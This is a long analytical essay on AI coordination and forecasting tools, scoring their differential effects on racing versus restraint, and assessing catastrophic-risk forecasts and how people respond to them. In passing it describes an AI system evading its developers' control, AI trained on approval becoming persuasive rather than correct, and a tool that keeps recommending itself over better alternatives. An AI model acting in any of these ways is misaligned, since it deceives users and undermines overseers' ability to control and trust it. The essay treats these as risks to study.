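If a tool needs rivals to take part, any of them can block it, so a racer can't use it alone. In Forethought's design for confidential monitoring, for example, two organizations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of one organization's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both sides, along with how confident it is that nobody hid or distorted the evidence. The auditor's operator then deletes the data.

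A negotiating agent that works for one side fails this test because its owner can use it against someone who has no such agent. Forethought proposes putting a neutral mediator between the agents, and both sides would have to accept it. One side would still sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and Forethought notes that impossibility theorems rule out a complete fix unless the parties give up many good deals.

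Wide access to a tool can counter its misuse. One example is what Forethought calls "charter tech", software that reads a constitution or a company's bylaws, predicts how people might abuse the rules and suggests safer ones. A plotter who alone had it would find the loopholes first, but if everyone has it, defenders can also find them and close them. This works only if defenders can act in time, and amending a constitution can take years. Wide access does not fix a system that predicts rivals' release dates, because every developer could then see how close the others are.

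### Does it speed up AI development?

Capability spillover happens when work on one tool also improves AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that tools on the periphery of AI research, such as automated negotiation, cause very little of it. A better negotiation app could hasten powerful AI only by adding to the hype that attracts investors, and could delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Both effects are probably small.

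Automated research, for example, fails the test because automating research in one field may help automate it in others. Forethought would still build some such tools, after comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if not building it delayed AI as a whole.

Forecasting is harder to score. A negotiation app can be a layer of software over an existing model, but Chandak and colleagues trained the model itself. They rewarded a fairly small model for correct predictions and calibrated probabilities. Its accuracy and calibration both improved, and the better calibration carried over to tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning that involve no forecasting. The researchers suggest that training at a larger scale may bring "emergent improvements" in reasoning about uncertainty and seeking out information, which they describe as long-standing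 challenges on the way to general intelligence. They have not tested this.

*Ask-E* (2026) reports a more direct case of spillover. Researchers trained a small model to write questions of a chosen difficulty, then tested it on competition mathematics with eight attempts at each problem. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the share it solved at least once rose from 87.8% to 90%, but its average score across all attempts fell from 68.1% to 67.4%. On 30 problems from 2025, the share solved at least once stayed the same and the average rose from 54.2% to 57.2%. These are small changes on short tests, but the model improved on two of the four measures without any new mathematical training data.

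How much general capability a funder buys also depends on how success is measured. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked which safety scores rise as language models become more capable. Across chat models, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The correlation was only 20.1% for calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right at that level of confidence.

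The two measures differ because the Brier score combines calibration with refinement, which is how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Refinement requires knowledge, so a prize for the best Brier score mostly rewards whoever has the strongest general model. Forethought has suggested that governments promise in advance to buy AI with particular helpful capabilities, perhaps as measured on benchmarks. If the benchmark were a Brier score, the promise would help fund general capability.

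Ren and colleagues found that stronger models get better scores, but this correlation doesn't show that working on a score makes a model stronger. There is also some evidence that calibration and accuracy can change separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only for correct answers, so it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a cautious one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this can worsen calibration while accuracy improves. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, their model's Brier scores were worse than if it had reported zero confidence in every answer.

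Funding tools only for low calibration error wouldn't work either, because a forecaster that always gives an event's average frequency is well calibrated but nearly useless. Chandak and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a model only on its Brier score, which gives little credit for a correct answer held with low confidence. The model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of the questions, and adding a reward for accuracy cut that to about 4%. A reasonable compromise is to fund better probabilities from a fixed, existing model, since Ren and colleagues think the Brier score may isolate calibration when used to compare techniques on a single model.

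AI does best where developers have a lot of training data or quick feedback, so Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, has warned for years that it could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy. Those are the subjects on which people deciding whether to race most need advice. Models that learned as much from a few examples as humans do could give good advice on them, but would also be better at nearly everything else. Dai asks whether anyone can get good judgment in data-poor fields without greatly increasing general capability and, if not, how to keep that capability from arriving before the world is ready.

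People could try to improve strategic decisions without models that learn faster. They could collect the missing data, for example by recording how experienced officials weighed hard decisions and how those decisions turned out. They could build better procedures around existing models, such as structured debates in which several models and people criticize a plan. Or they could help groups of people get better at strategy, without trying to make AI a better strategist. Nobody knows how much these approaches can achieve, so a tool that promises wise strategic advice should get a question mark for spillover.

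Dai also gives a reason to accept some spillover. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a 2026 post, suggests that AIs with enough strategic sense might realize that letting AI keep improving itself is too dangerous, and might help people arrange a pause. It also says the effort could backfire if those AIs are not aligned, meaning they do not reliably pursue what people want.

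### Would someone build it anyway?

Forethought sees clear commercial incentives for faster and cheaper facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking, so a negotiation app for businesses fails this question. Confidential monitoring passes because it may need a large upfront investment, today's models are less suited to it, and many of the benefits go to people who would never pay for it. A tool that fails as a general product can still pass in a neglected niche such as diplomacy, where Forethought expects slower adoption of coordination tools than in business, even though the stakes may be very high.

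The appendices to Forethought's 2025 essay list several ways early funding can be wasted. The market may already be filling the gap, or may return to its old path once the funding ends. Automation may make the same work cost almost nothing a year later. The underlying technology may also change, as when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. Early funding is still worthwhile if the timing is crucial or an early lead compounds. Forethought therefore prefers high-quality datasets, which remain useful when the model changes, to software that improves one model.

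"Someone would build it anyway" can also excuse a harmful project. Forethought argues that coordination tools are close to inevitable, so careful people should get involved early and shape them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market would produce a version worth −2 and a careful developer could produce one worth −0.5. If the careful version replaces the other, backing it improves the outcome by 1.5, even though it is harmful. If both end up in use, backing it adds 0.5 of harm. Anyone who relies on this argument needs evidence that users would choose the careful version and drop the other.

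### Can people notice its mistakes and undo them?

Short-range forecasting passes because events settle each question within months, so a bad forecaster soon has a bad record. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes this as access to ground truth and predicts that it will matter more as AI takes over improving these tools, because an automated process can improve only what it can measure. Events will also settle a forecast about an unprecedented catastrophe, but they may do so too late to help anyone.

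Software that does conceptual research fails the scoring because people are poor judges of whether a new concept has clarified a problem or merely feels satisfying. Training a system on their approval could therefore make it persuasive instead of right. Forethought calls this "epistemic misalignment" and worries that people might not detect it. It gives the example of a civilization that hands its future to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious.

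People also need to be able to stop using a tool after they notice a mistake. Forethought's other main worry is "trust lock-in". For example, a misinformation tracker might gain a good early reputation that it doesn't deserve and then keep recommending itself over better alternatives. Forethought proposes letting outsiders audit such systems, so that evidence can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

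Tools for making binding commitments carry a related danger, since Forethought has warned that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. Its design for automated arbitration handles this danger better because it allows appeals. The system can enforce its judgments by moving money automatically, but the loser can pay a small fee for a second review, pay a larger fee for a review by human auditors, and finally go to court.

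### Collusion and coups

Forethought's proposal for democratic oversight passes the question about concealment. An AI system would read an institution's internal records in a secure environment, compare them with its public claims and report inconsistencies without releasing the records. Forethought thinks such a system could have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which the faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

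Forethought's proposed "background networking" tool fails this test. It would use people's chat logs, search histories and social media posts to introduce them to others who want the same things. If the data were widely available, governments and companies could use it for surveillance. If the data were private, criminals could find each other without being noticed. Forethought is not sure how best to solve this problem.

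Forethought names three harms that coordination tools could cause. AI companies could collude against everyone else, a small group could plot a coup, and people could become more selfish as automated deals replace the social ties that reward decent behavior. These harms are possible because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* explains, people can use skill at cooperation to exclude others, and some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones.

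A coup poses much the same coordination problem as a pause in AI development. An officer who rebels alone goes to prison, so each one joins only if confident that enough others will, and even asking a colleague is dangerous. A confidential mediator would remove the danger of asking by letting officers register their willingness and revealing the names only when enough of them had signed up. The same mediator would let five laboratories each promise to pause if the other four did.

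Inspection tools can also help companies collude. Price-fixing agreements often collapse because members secretly undercut each other, and an auditor that could confirm compliance without exposing anyone's accounts would hold them together. Even an agreement to pause could be partly collusion, since it might protect existing laboratories from new competitors as well as protecting the public from a dangerous model.

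These tools would arguably help the public more than they help plotters. Forethought observes that small groups with clear interests often already find it easier to recognize and act on them. Millions of people with a shared but diffuse interest find this very hard, so they have more to gain. But Forethought also expects wealthy users to benefit first by default, because the tools could be expensive to run and governments and the public respond less to commercial incentives.

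For a funder, much depends on what a tool keeps secret. The parties to an inspection agreement can keep technical data confidential while publishing their names, the terms and the questions the auditor will answer. Plotters couldn't use a system that published those details. A funder could require such publication as a condition of the grant, although someone else could still build a version without it.

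### Estimate the differential effect

The table applies the seven questions to a private forecasting service that sells to any laboratory and to a joint inspection tool that two rival developers must both agree to use.

| Question | Private forecasting tool | Joint inspection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Danger or winning | Either, depending on what the subscriber asks | Whether a rival is keeping its promise |
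| Needs rivals to take part | No | Yes |
| Wide access cancels misuse | No, because every developer sees its rivals more clearly | Both parties already have it |
| Speeds up AI development | Perhaps, if training improves the underlying model | Very little |
| Someone would build it anyway | Probably, because investors want it | Probably not |
| Mistakes come to light and people can undo them | Quickly, for short-range questions | Slowly, because successful cheating looks like compliance, though either party can withdraw |
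| Conceals plans | Yes, because nobody else sees what a subscriber asks | Not if the parties publish the agreement |

To estimate the differential effect, the funder can then multiply the chance that careful actors use the tool by the benefit if they do, and subtract the chance that racing actors use it times the harm if they do. All the numbers below are invented and use a scale where 10 is a large reduction in danger.

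Suppose the forecasting tool has a 0.3 chance of changing a careful actor's decision, worth +10, and a 0.7 chance of changing a racing actor's decision, worth −4, so it scores 3 − 2.8 = +0.2. The inspection tool has only a 0.2 chance of acceptance, also worth +10, and a 0.2 chance of misuse, worth −3, so it scores 2 − 0.6 = +1.4.

Both scores are positive, but the forecasting tool's is less certain. It falls to −0.2 if the chance of racing use is 0.8 instead of 0.7, and few people could estimate that probability to within a tenth. The next table shows how far each estimate could move, with the others fixed, before each tool did more harm than good.

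| Estimate | Forecasting tool | Inspection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of careful use or acceptance | 0.3, turns negative below 0.28 | 0.2, turns negative below 0.06 |
| Benefit | 10, turns negative below 9.3 | 10, turns negative below 3 |
| Chance of racing use or misuse | 0.7, turns negative above 0.75 | 0.2, turns negative above 0.67 |
| Harm | 4, turns negative above 4.3 | 3, turns negative above 10 |

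Several estimates can be wrong at once, so the funder should also vary them together. If each of the four can be a quarter higher or lower, there are 16 combinations. The forecasting tool scores above zero in 11 of them, so its +0.2 is very weak evidence that it would do good. The inspection tool scores above zero in all 16, with a worst score of about +0.19. It is therefore robustly positive over that range, meaning that it stays beneficial when the doubtful assumptions vary.

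The inspection tool is more robust partly because it is harder to use. A joint inspection needs both sides' agreement, whereas anyone can subscribe to the forecasting service, including the racers, who may be its keenest customers. If the talks fail, the main loss is the money spent on building the inspection tool. If misuse can happen only after both sides accept the tool, the chance of misuse can't exceed 0.2, far below the 0.67 at which the tool would start to do harm. The score does omit one possible harm, which is that each developer may take a refusal as a sign that the other intends to race.

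The inspection tool looks safe only because its misuse got a low score. If an inspector leaked the leader's methods to a reckless rival, the harm might be 10 instead of 3, which would cancel the benefit. A funder who thinks such a leak is likely should not back the tool until its design prevents one.

Spillover also lowers both tools' scores. If training the forecasting system speeds up AI development enough to subtract 0.3, its score falls to −0.1. The inspection tool would still score +1.1 after the same deduction.

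### What a score can't settle

Forethought has thought about these tools more than almost anyone, but it says it isn't confident which kinds of coordination technology are best to build and hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else. It expects projects that choose their direction carefully to be beneficial. It names transparent facilitation and widely deployed charter tech as applications that seem robustly good, but these examples are closer to hunches than findings, since it also asks for more analysis of which versions, "if any", are robustly good.

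Its examples do fairly well on the seven questions. Transparent facilitation is hard to misuse, but Forethought expects commercial demand for facilitation, so a funder might add little. It also gives rival laboratories no new reason to trust each other. Charter tech is safe once it is widely deployed, but risky while only a few people have it. To avoid that risk, a developer would have to release it to everyone at once, or start with the institutions whose rules it would test.

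The scores also include judgments about who should hold power, which the labels "careful" and "racing" can hide. Forethought acknowledges that deciding whether a shift in power is good depends partly on such judgments and partly on predictions about a society that AI may have changed a great deal. Suppose a funder believes that the leading laboratory is the most responsible one and is right to race to stay ahead. If that laboratory accounts for half of the racing use, the funder might count its use as harmless, which would raise the forecasting tool's score from +0.2 to +1.6.

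The same thing can happen to the inspection tool. Suppose the agreement covers only the two leading laboratories and helps them keep everyone else out. Someone who fears that kind of concentration of power might subtract 8 from the benefit of 10, lowering the score from +1.4 to −0.2. The two scorers could agree completely on how the tool works and still disagree about whether to fund it.

A funder can at least make the disagreement visible by giving the effect on power its own line in the score and asking someone with different politics to fill it in. A tool that scores positive in both versions is a much safer choice. If only one version is positive, changing the design may help. For example, letting any laboratory join the inspection agreement on the same terms would remove much of the reason for subtracting 8.

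## Produce catastrophic-risk estimates that deserve trust

In the race between two developers, the results depended almost entirely on p, the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. Someone has to estimate p, and a reader who sees a published figure of 0.4% or 20% needs a way to judge how good the estimators are. The standard method for judging ordinary forecasts mostly fails for catastrophes, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

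### How to score an ordinary forecast

When a calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. Suppose three forecasters each judge the same 20 events, of which 10 happen. Anna says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for 10 of the events, 8 of which happen, and 20% for the other 10, 2 of which happen. Carla sorts the events as Ben does but says 95% and 5%.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

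| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.16 |
| Carla | No, overconfident | 0.18 |

Anna only repeats the average frequency. Carla knows as much as Ben, but her penalty for each of her four misses is 0.90, compared with 0.64 for each of his.

Under this rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when r equals p.

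### Why a good record says little about a 1% risk

The penalty is tiny when both numbers are small. Someone who says 3% about events whose true probability is 1% loses 0.0004 per question on average. In October 2025 the best AI model on a public forecasting test scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The gap between those scores is fifty times as large as that loss, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of three about every rare event and still rank near the top.

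Counting events is a slow way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. In 300 independent cases, a true 1% produces about three events and a true 3% produces about nine. A judge who chooses 3% after seeing six or more events, and 1% otherwise, will be wrong 8% of the time if the truth is 1% and 11% of the time if it is 3%. With only 30 cases, the chance of seeing no events is 74% if the risk is 1% and 40% if it is 3%, so a record with no events does little to distinguish them. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

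Whether the estimated risk of catastrophe is 1% or 3% can decide whether restraint is possible. In the race model that set the value of mutual restraint at zero, a leader who thinks catastrophe is 49 times as bad as winning is good has a risk threshold of 2%, so they would race at 1% and might hold back at 3%.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to estimate such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on the various dangers and superforecasters with good records on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants worked through four stages, first alone and later in teams. The organizers paid for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion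 Tournament* explains.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters. Participants were paid to argue over their forecasts for four months, but neither group changed its estimates much.

The tournament couldn't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicts what another group of careful forecasters will say, and earns more the closer the prediction is. If the groups can't confer, the best guide to the other group's answer should be the evidence. In a 2021 experiment, Ezra Karger, now the institute's research director, and his colleagues found that this method worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions with checkable answers. But two groups with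 the same blind spot will still agree and be rewarded for it. And when the groups differ as much as these did, a participant can predict the other group's median without believing it.

### Did accurate forecasters hold different views on risk?

Another substitute is to give more weight to the long-range estimates of people who do best on questions that resolve soon. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

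Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, for example, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters had expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

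Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about extinction, so the check gives no reason to prefer the 1% estimate to the 6% one. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

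### Finding the questions that would change minds

Most near-term questions wouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction even if the answer surprised them. Conditional trees are a way to find the ones that would. An interviewer asks an expert to name an event in the next few years that would greatly change their estimate, how likely that event is, and what their estimate would become if it did or didn't happen. Suppose an expert's estimate is 5%. They think there is a 20% chance that an AI system will evade its developers' control by 2030, and they would move to 13% if it did and 3% if it didn't. The numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%, and the question is informative because the two conditional estimates are far apart. The interviewer can repeat the process along each branch.

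The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2024 with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. However, that comparison uses estimates from eight superforecasters, so it measures how much they expected to change their minds, and nobody has yet seen whether they do.

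In another 2024 study, the institute asked 22 people from opposing camps to look for such questions together, a method called adversarial collaboration. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The groups were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, with the skeptics giving it a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

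Waiting until 2030 will therefore not settle much of this dispute, but the study did show where the groups differed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this more useful to decision-makers than consensus. They want to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

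### Combining experts and superforecasters

Pooling forecasts works well on ordinary questions. In the tournament's near-term check, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. On extinction, pooling can hide the disagreement, and the result depends heavily on the pooling method. If the 2024 study's two groups were the same size and every member held the group's median view, the plain average would be about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, a common alternative, gives about 1.7%. The leader with the 2% threshold might hold back after reading the first figure and race after reading the second, though both come from the same opinions.

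Giving more weight to either AI researchers or superforecasters would require evidence that one group is better at this kind of question. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for choosing the weights, since AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast. Publishing both groups' medians is therefore more honest than publishing one pooled number.

### The expert panel and its slow median

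In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Some of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. The median expert expected the best AI score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent results suggested the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

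The panel may have been too cautious again in the spring. Panelists predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was more than four-fifths of the rise the median expert had predicted, less than three weeks after the survey opened.

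A panel that underestimates AI's abilities may also underestimate its dangers, at least for dates in the near future, though someone can expect rapid progress and still think that developers will keep control. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), reports two explanations for the repeated errors. Some experts count them as a single mistake, because AI abilities tend to advance together, and expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI, and that it works better to extrapolate from a big idea such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Neither explanation is enough to determine how much to correct a risk estimate.

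### How well AI systems forecast now

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' probabilities for events that haven't happened yet with human forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the others from sources such as economic and conflict databases. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the panel's median superforecaster expected in February 2026 that AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028.

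By July, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was slightly ahead on the market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

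The market questions also come with the market price, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 entries that ForecastBench had tested by August 11 and found that 442 scored worse than that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than staying close to the market price.

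*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A buyer therefore can't assume any given AI forecaster is as good as the best bots.

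On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The fall cup runs until January 1, 2027.

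Earlier claims of parity deserve less weight. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, found that none had ruled out statistical noise or leakage, where a system tested on past questions has access to information from after the event. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid leakage by asking about the future.

### What these results don't show

All of these tests cover short-range questions. For example, all 297 scored questions in the Metaculus (2026) spring contest had resolved by May. Alexander, drawing on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes what remains untested, and this includes most of the questions someone worried about a race would want to ask.

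- Conditional questions ask how likely something is if something else happens. When the institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.
- Causal questions ask what a decision would change. If pauses tend to follow frightening accidents, the risk might be higher in worlds with a pause even though the pause itself reduces it. The institute is testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay it with one thing changed.
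- AI progress itself has repeatedly defeated both human and AI forecasters. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander lists among their failures. Telling an AI system to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because it just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what follows.
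- Forecasts over decades have almost no record. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and all of its forecasters were human.

Metaculus's new Autocast tool takes any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes asking it whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's record on elections and oil prices is almost no help in judging whether its answer is right. Forethought notes that historical frequencies help least on many of the most important questions, and wants developers to publish where their systems do badly as well as where they do well. A system that declined to give a figure for extinction, or gave a range with a warning, would be more trustworthy than one that always returned a single number.

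### Using a forecast to structure scenarios

Planners can use a forecast without trusting its exact probability. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of artificial general intelligence with military contingencies. Defense planners may never agree on how likely an attack is, but they prepare for attacks that are plausible and would do great damage. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts the same way, and to set triggers in advance for revising their plans. Their examples include AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without human help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

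They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, since an official can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular action would change it. AI systems aren't yet reliable on these questions, so people still have to do much of this forecasting.

Planning with scenarios makes good use of a weak estimate but doesn't improve it, so this advice suits preparing for a danger better than choosing between racing and restraint. A ministry can write an emergency plan without knowing whether a danger has a probability of 1% or 10%. A developer deciding whether to hold back may need to know which side of a threshold the probability falls on, and planning for both cases doesn't answer that. Even a ministry needs rough probabilities to choose which of many terrible scenarios to prepare for.

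### Checks before relying on a published figure

The first thing to check is the question the forecasters answered. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the expert panel, wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The panelists had predicted what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. A panelist certain that 23% would choose it and a panelist who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it could both answer 23%. The institute had made the same mistake, and changed its wording after readers objected. Definitions matter just as much. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that can outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

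Risk figures also need a time span. A constant 5% chance per decade would add up to about 32% by 2100, so "5%" can describe very different levels of risk.

The panel's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80%. Since a median year implies a 50% chance by then, this suggests an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The figure is rough because medians don't combine exactly, but giving the year without the condition makes the forecast sound more confident than it was.

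Reports of a median estimate should also give the spread. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The top quarter of experts put it at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%. Opinions on extinction risk differ by more than a factor of a hundred, so a figure without its spread is close to meaningless.

Finally, the reader should ask what the forecaster gains from a high or a low number. An AI company's leader can raise money by predicting powerful systems soon, and a safety organization can raise money by predicting disaster. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a reason to doubt that AI has caught up with them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They disclose that large language models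 drafted most of their text, which human researchers then checked and revised. If extinction happened, no one would be left to hold a 0.1% estimate against the forecasters who gave it. It is fair to ask them, and anyone who says 20%, for forecasts about the next two or three years that can be checked.

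## Predict whether a risk estimate will lead to caution, fatalism or racing

Suppose a respected panel announces that racing to build advanced AI carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. One laboratory director phones a rival to propose a pause. A regulator decides that a foreign laboratory will build the dangerous system whatever happens, and drops a rule that would have burdened only domestic companies. Another director, who trusts their own laboratory most with a technology this dangerous, asks for a bigger budget. All three believe the figure, but they have different beliefs about their rivals and themselves.

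In the two-developer game, p is the chance that racing causes a catastrophe, and q is a developer's confidence that its rival will hold back. The same p can lead to caution, fatalism or racing.

| Response | Belief about the danger | Belief about rivals | In the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Everyone shares it, and holding back lowers it | They will probably hold back too | p is above 0.2 and q is above 5 / (1 + 20p) |
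| Fatalism | Everyone shares it, and nothing the reader does will change it | They will go ahead regardless | q is near 0, and the reader can't gain by joining |
| Racing | It is smaller, or more worth risking, if the reader's side wins | They will go ahead regardless | q is too low for restraint to pay, and the reader can gain by joining |

Fatalism and racing both start from a low q. In the game, a developer always does better by racing if its rival races, so a developer that loses hope races. The people who give up are those who can't race, such as regulators, voters, and a laboratory's own safety staff, who may stop raising objections.

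Suppose a developer is 70% confident that its rival will hold back and thinks p is 0.25. It races, because at that level of danger it would need 83% confidence to hold back. A new estimate of 0.4 lowers the required confidence to 56%, so the developer can hold back. But if the news coverage focuses on rivals that are racing anyway, its confidence may drop to 50%, and it will race despite believing the higher estimate.

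The director who wants a bigger budget is harder to persuade. Suppose this director thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if the rival wins and 20% likely if their own laboratory wins, and that each would have an even chance of winning if both raced. If the rival is certain to race, staying out is worth −8 and joining is worth −1, so joining is better by 7. If a new estimate doubles both risks, staying out is worth −16 and joining is worth −7, so joining is better by 9. This is an example of Tan's "saviour premium". The higher estimate also has a good effect, because it lowers the value of racing against a restrained rival from 6 to 2. The director would now hold back if they were 69% confident that the rival would too, whereas before the new estimate they would have been indifferent even if they were certain of it.

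### When nobody knows where the line is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups respond to a shared danger by putting 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a disaster cost everyone €15. Each student also received €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody could end up in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

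Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold (150 chips) and the loss (€15) avoided disaster. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In the remaining 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none avoided disaster. These groups aimed higher, proposing about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80.

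The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else buys 15, a student who buys fewer saves a few euros and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for a €1 chip. The whole group gets back €2, so the group gains from each chip even though its buyer loses money.

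In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how narrow the range would have to be for cooperation to hold. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail if the range was wider than about 16 chips.

| Possible threshold | Buyer's expected return on a €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster for certain | Students who kept their pledges |
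|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05, if the chip is decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

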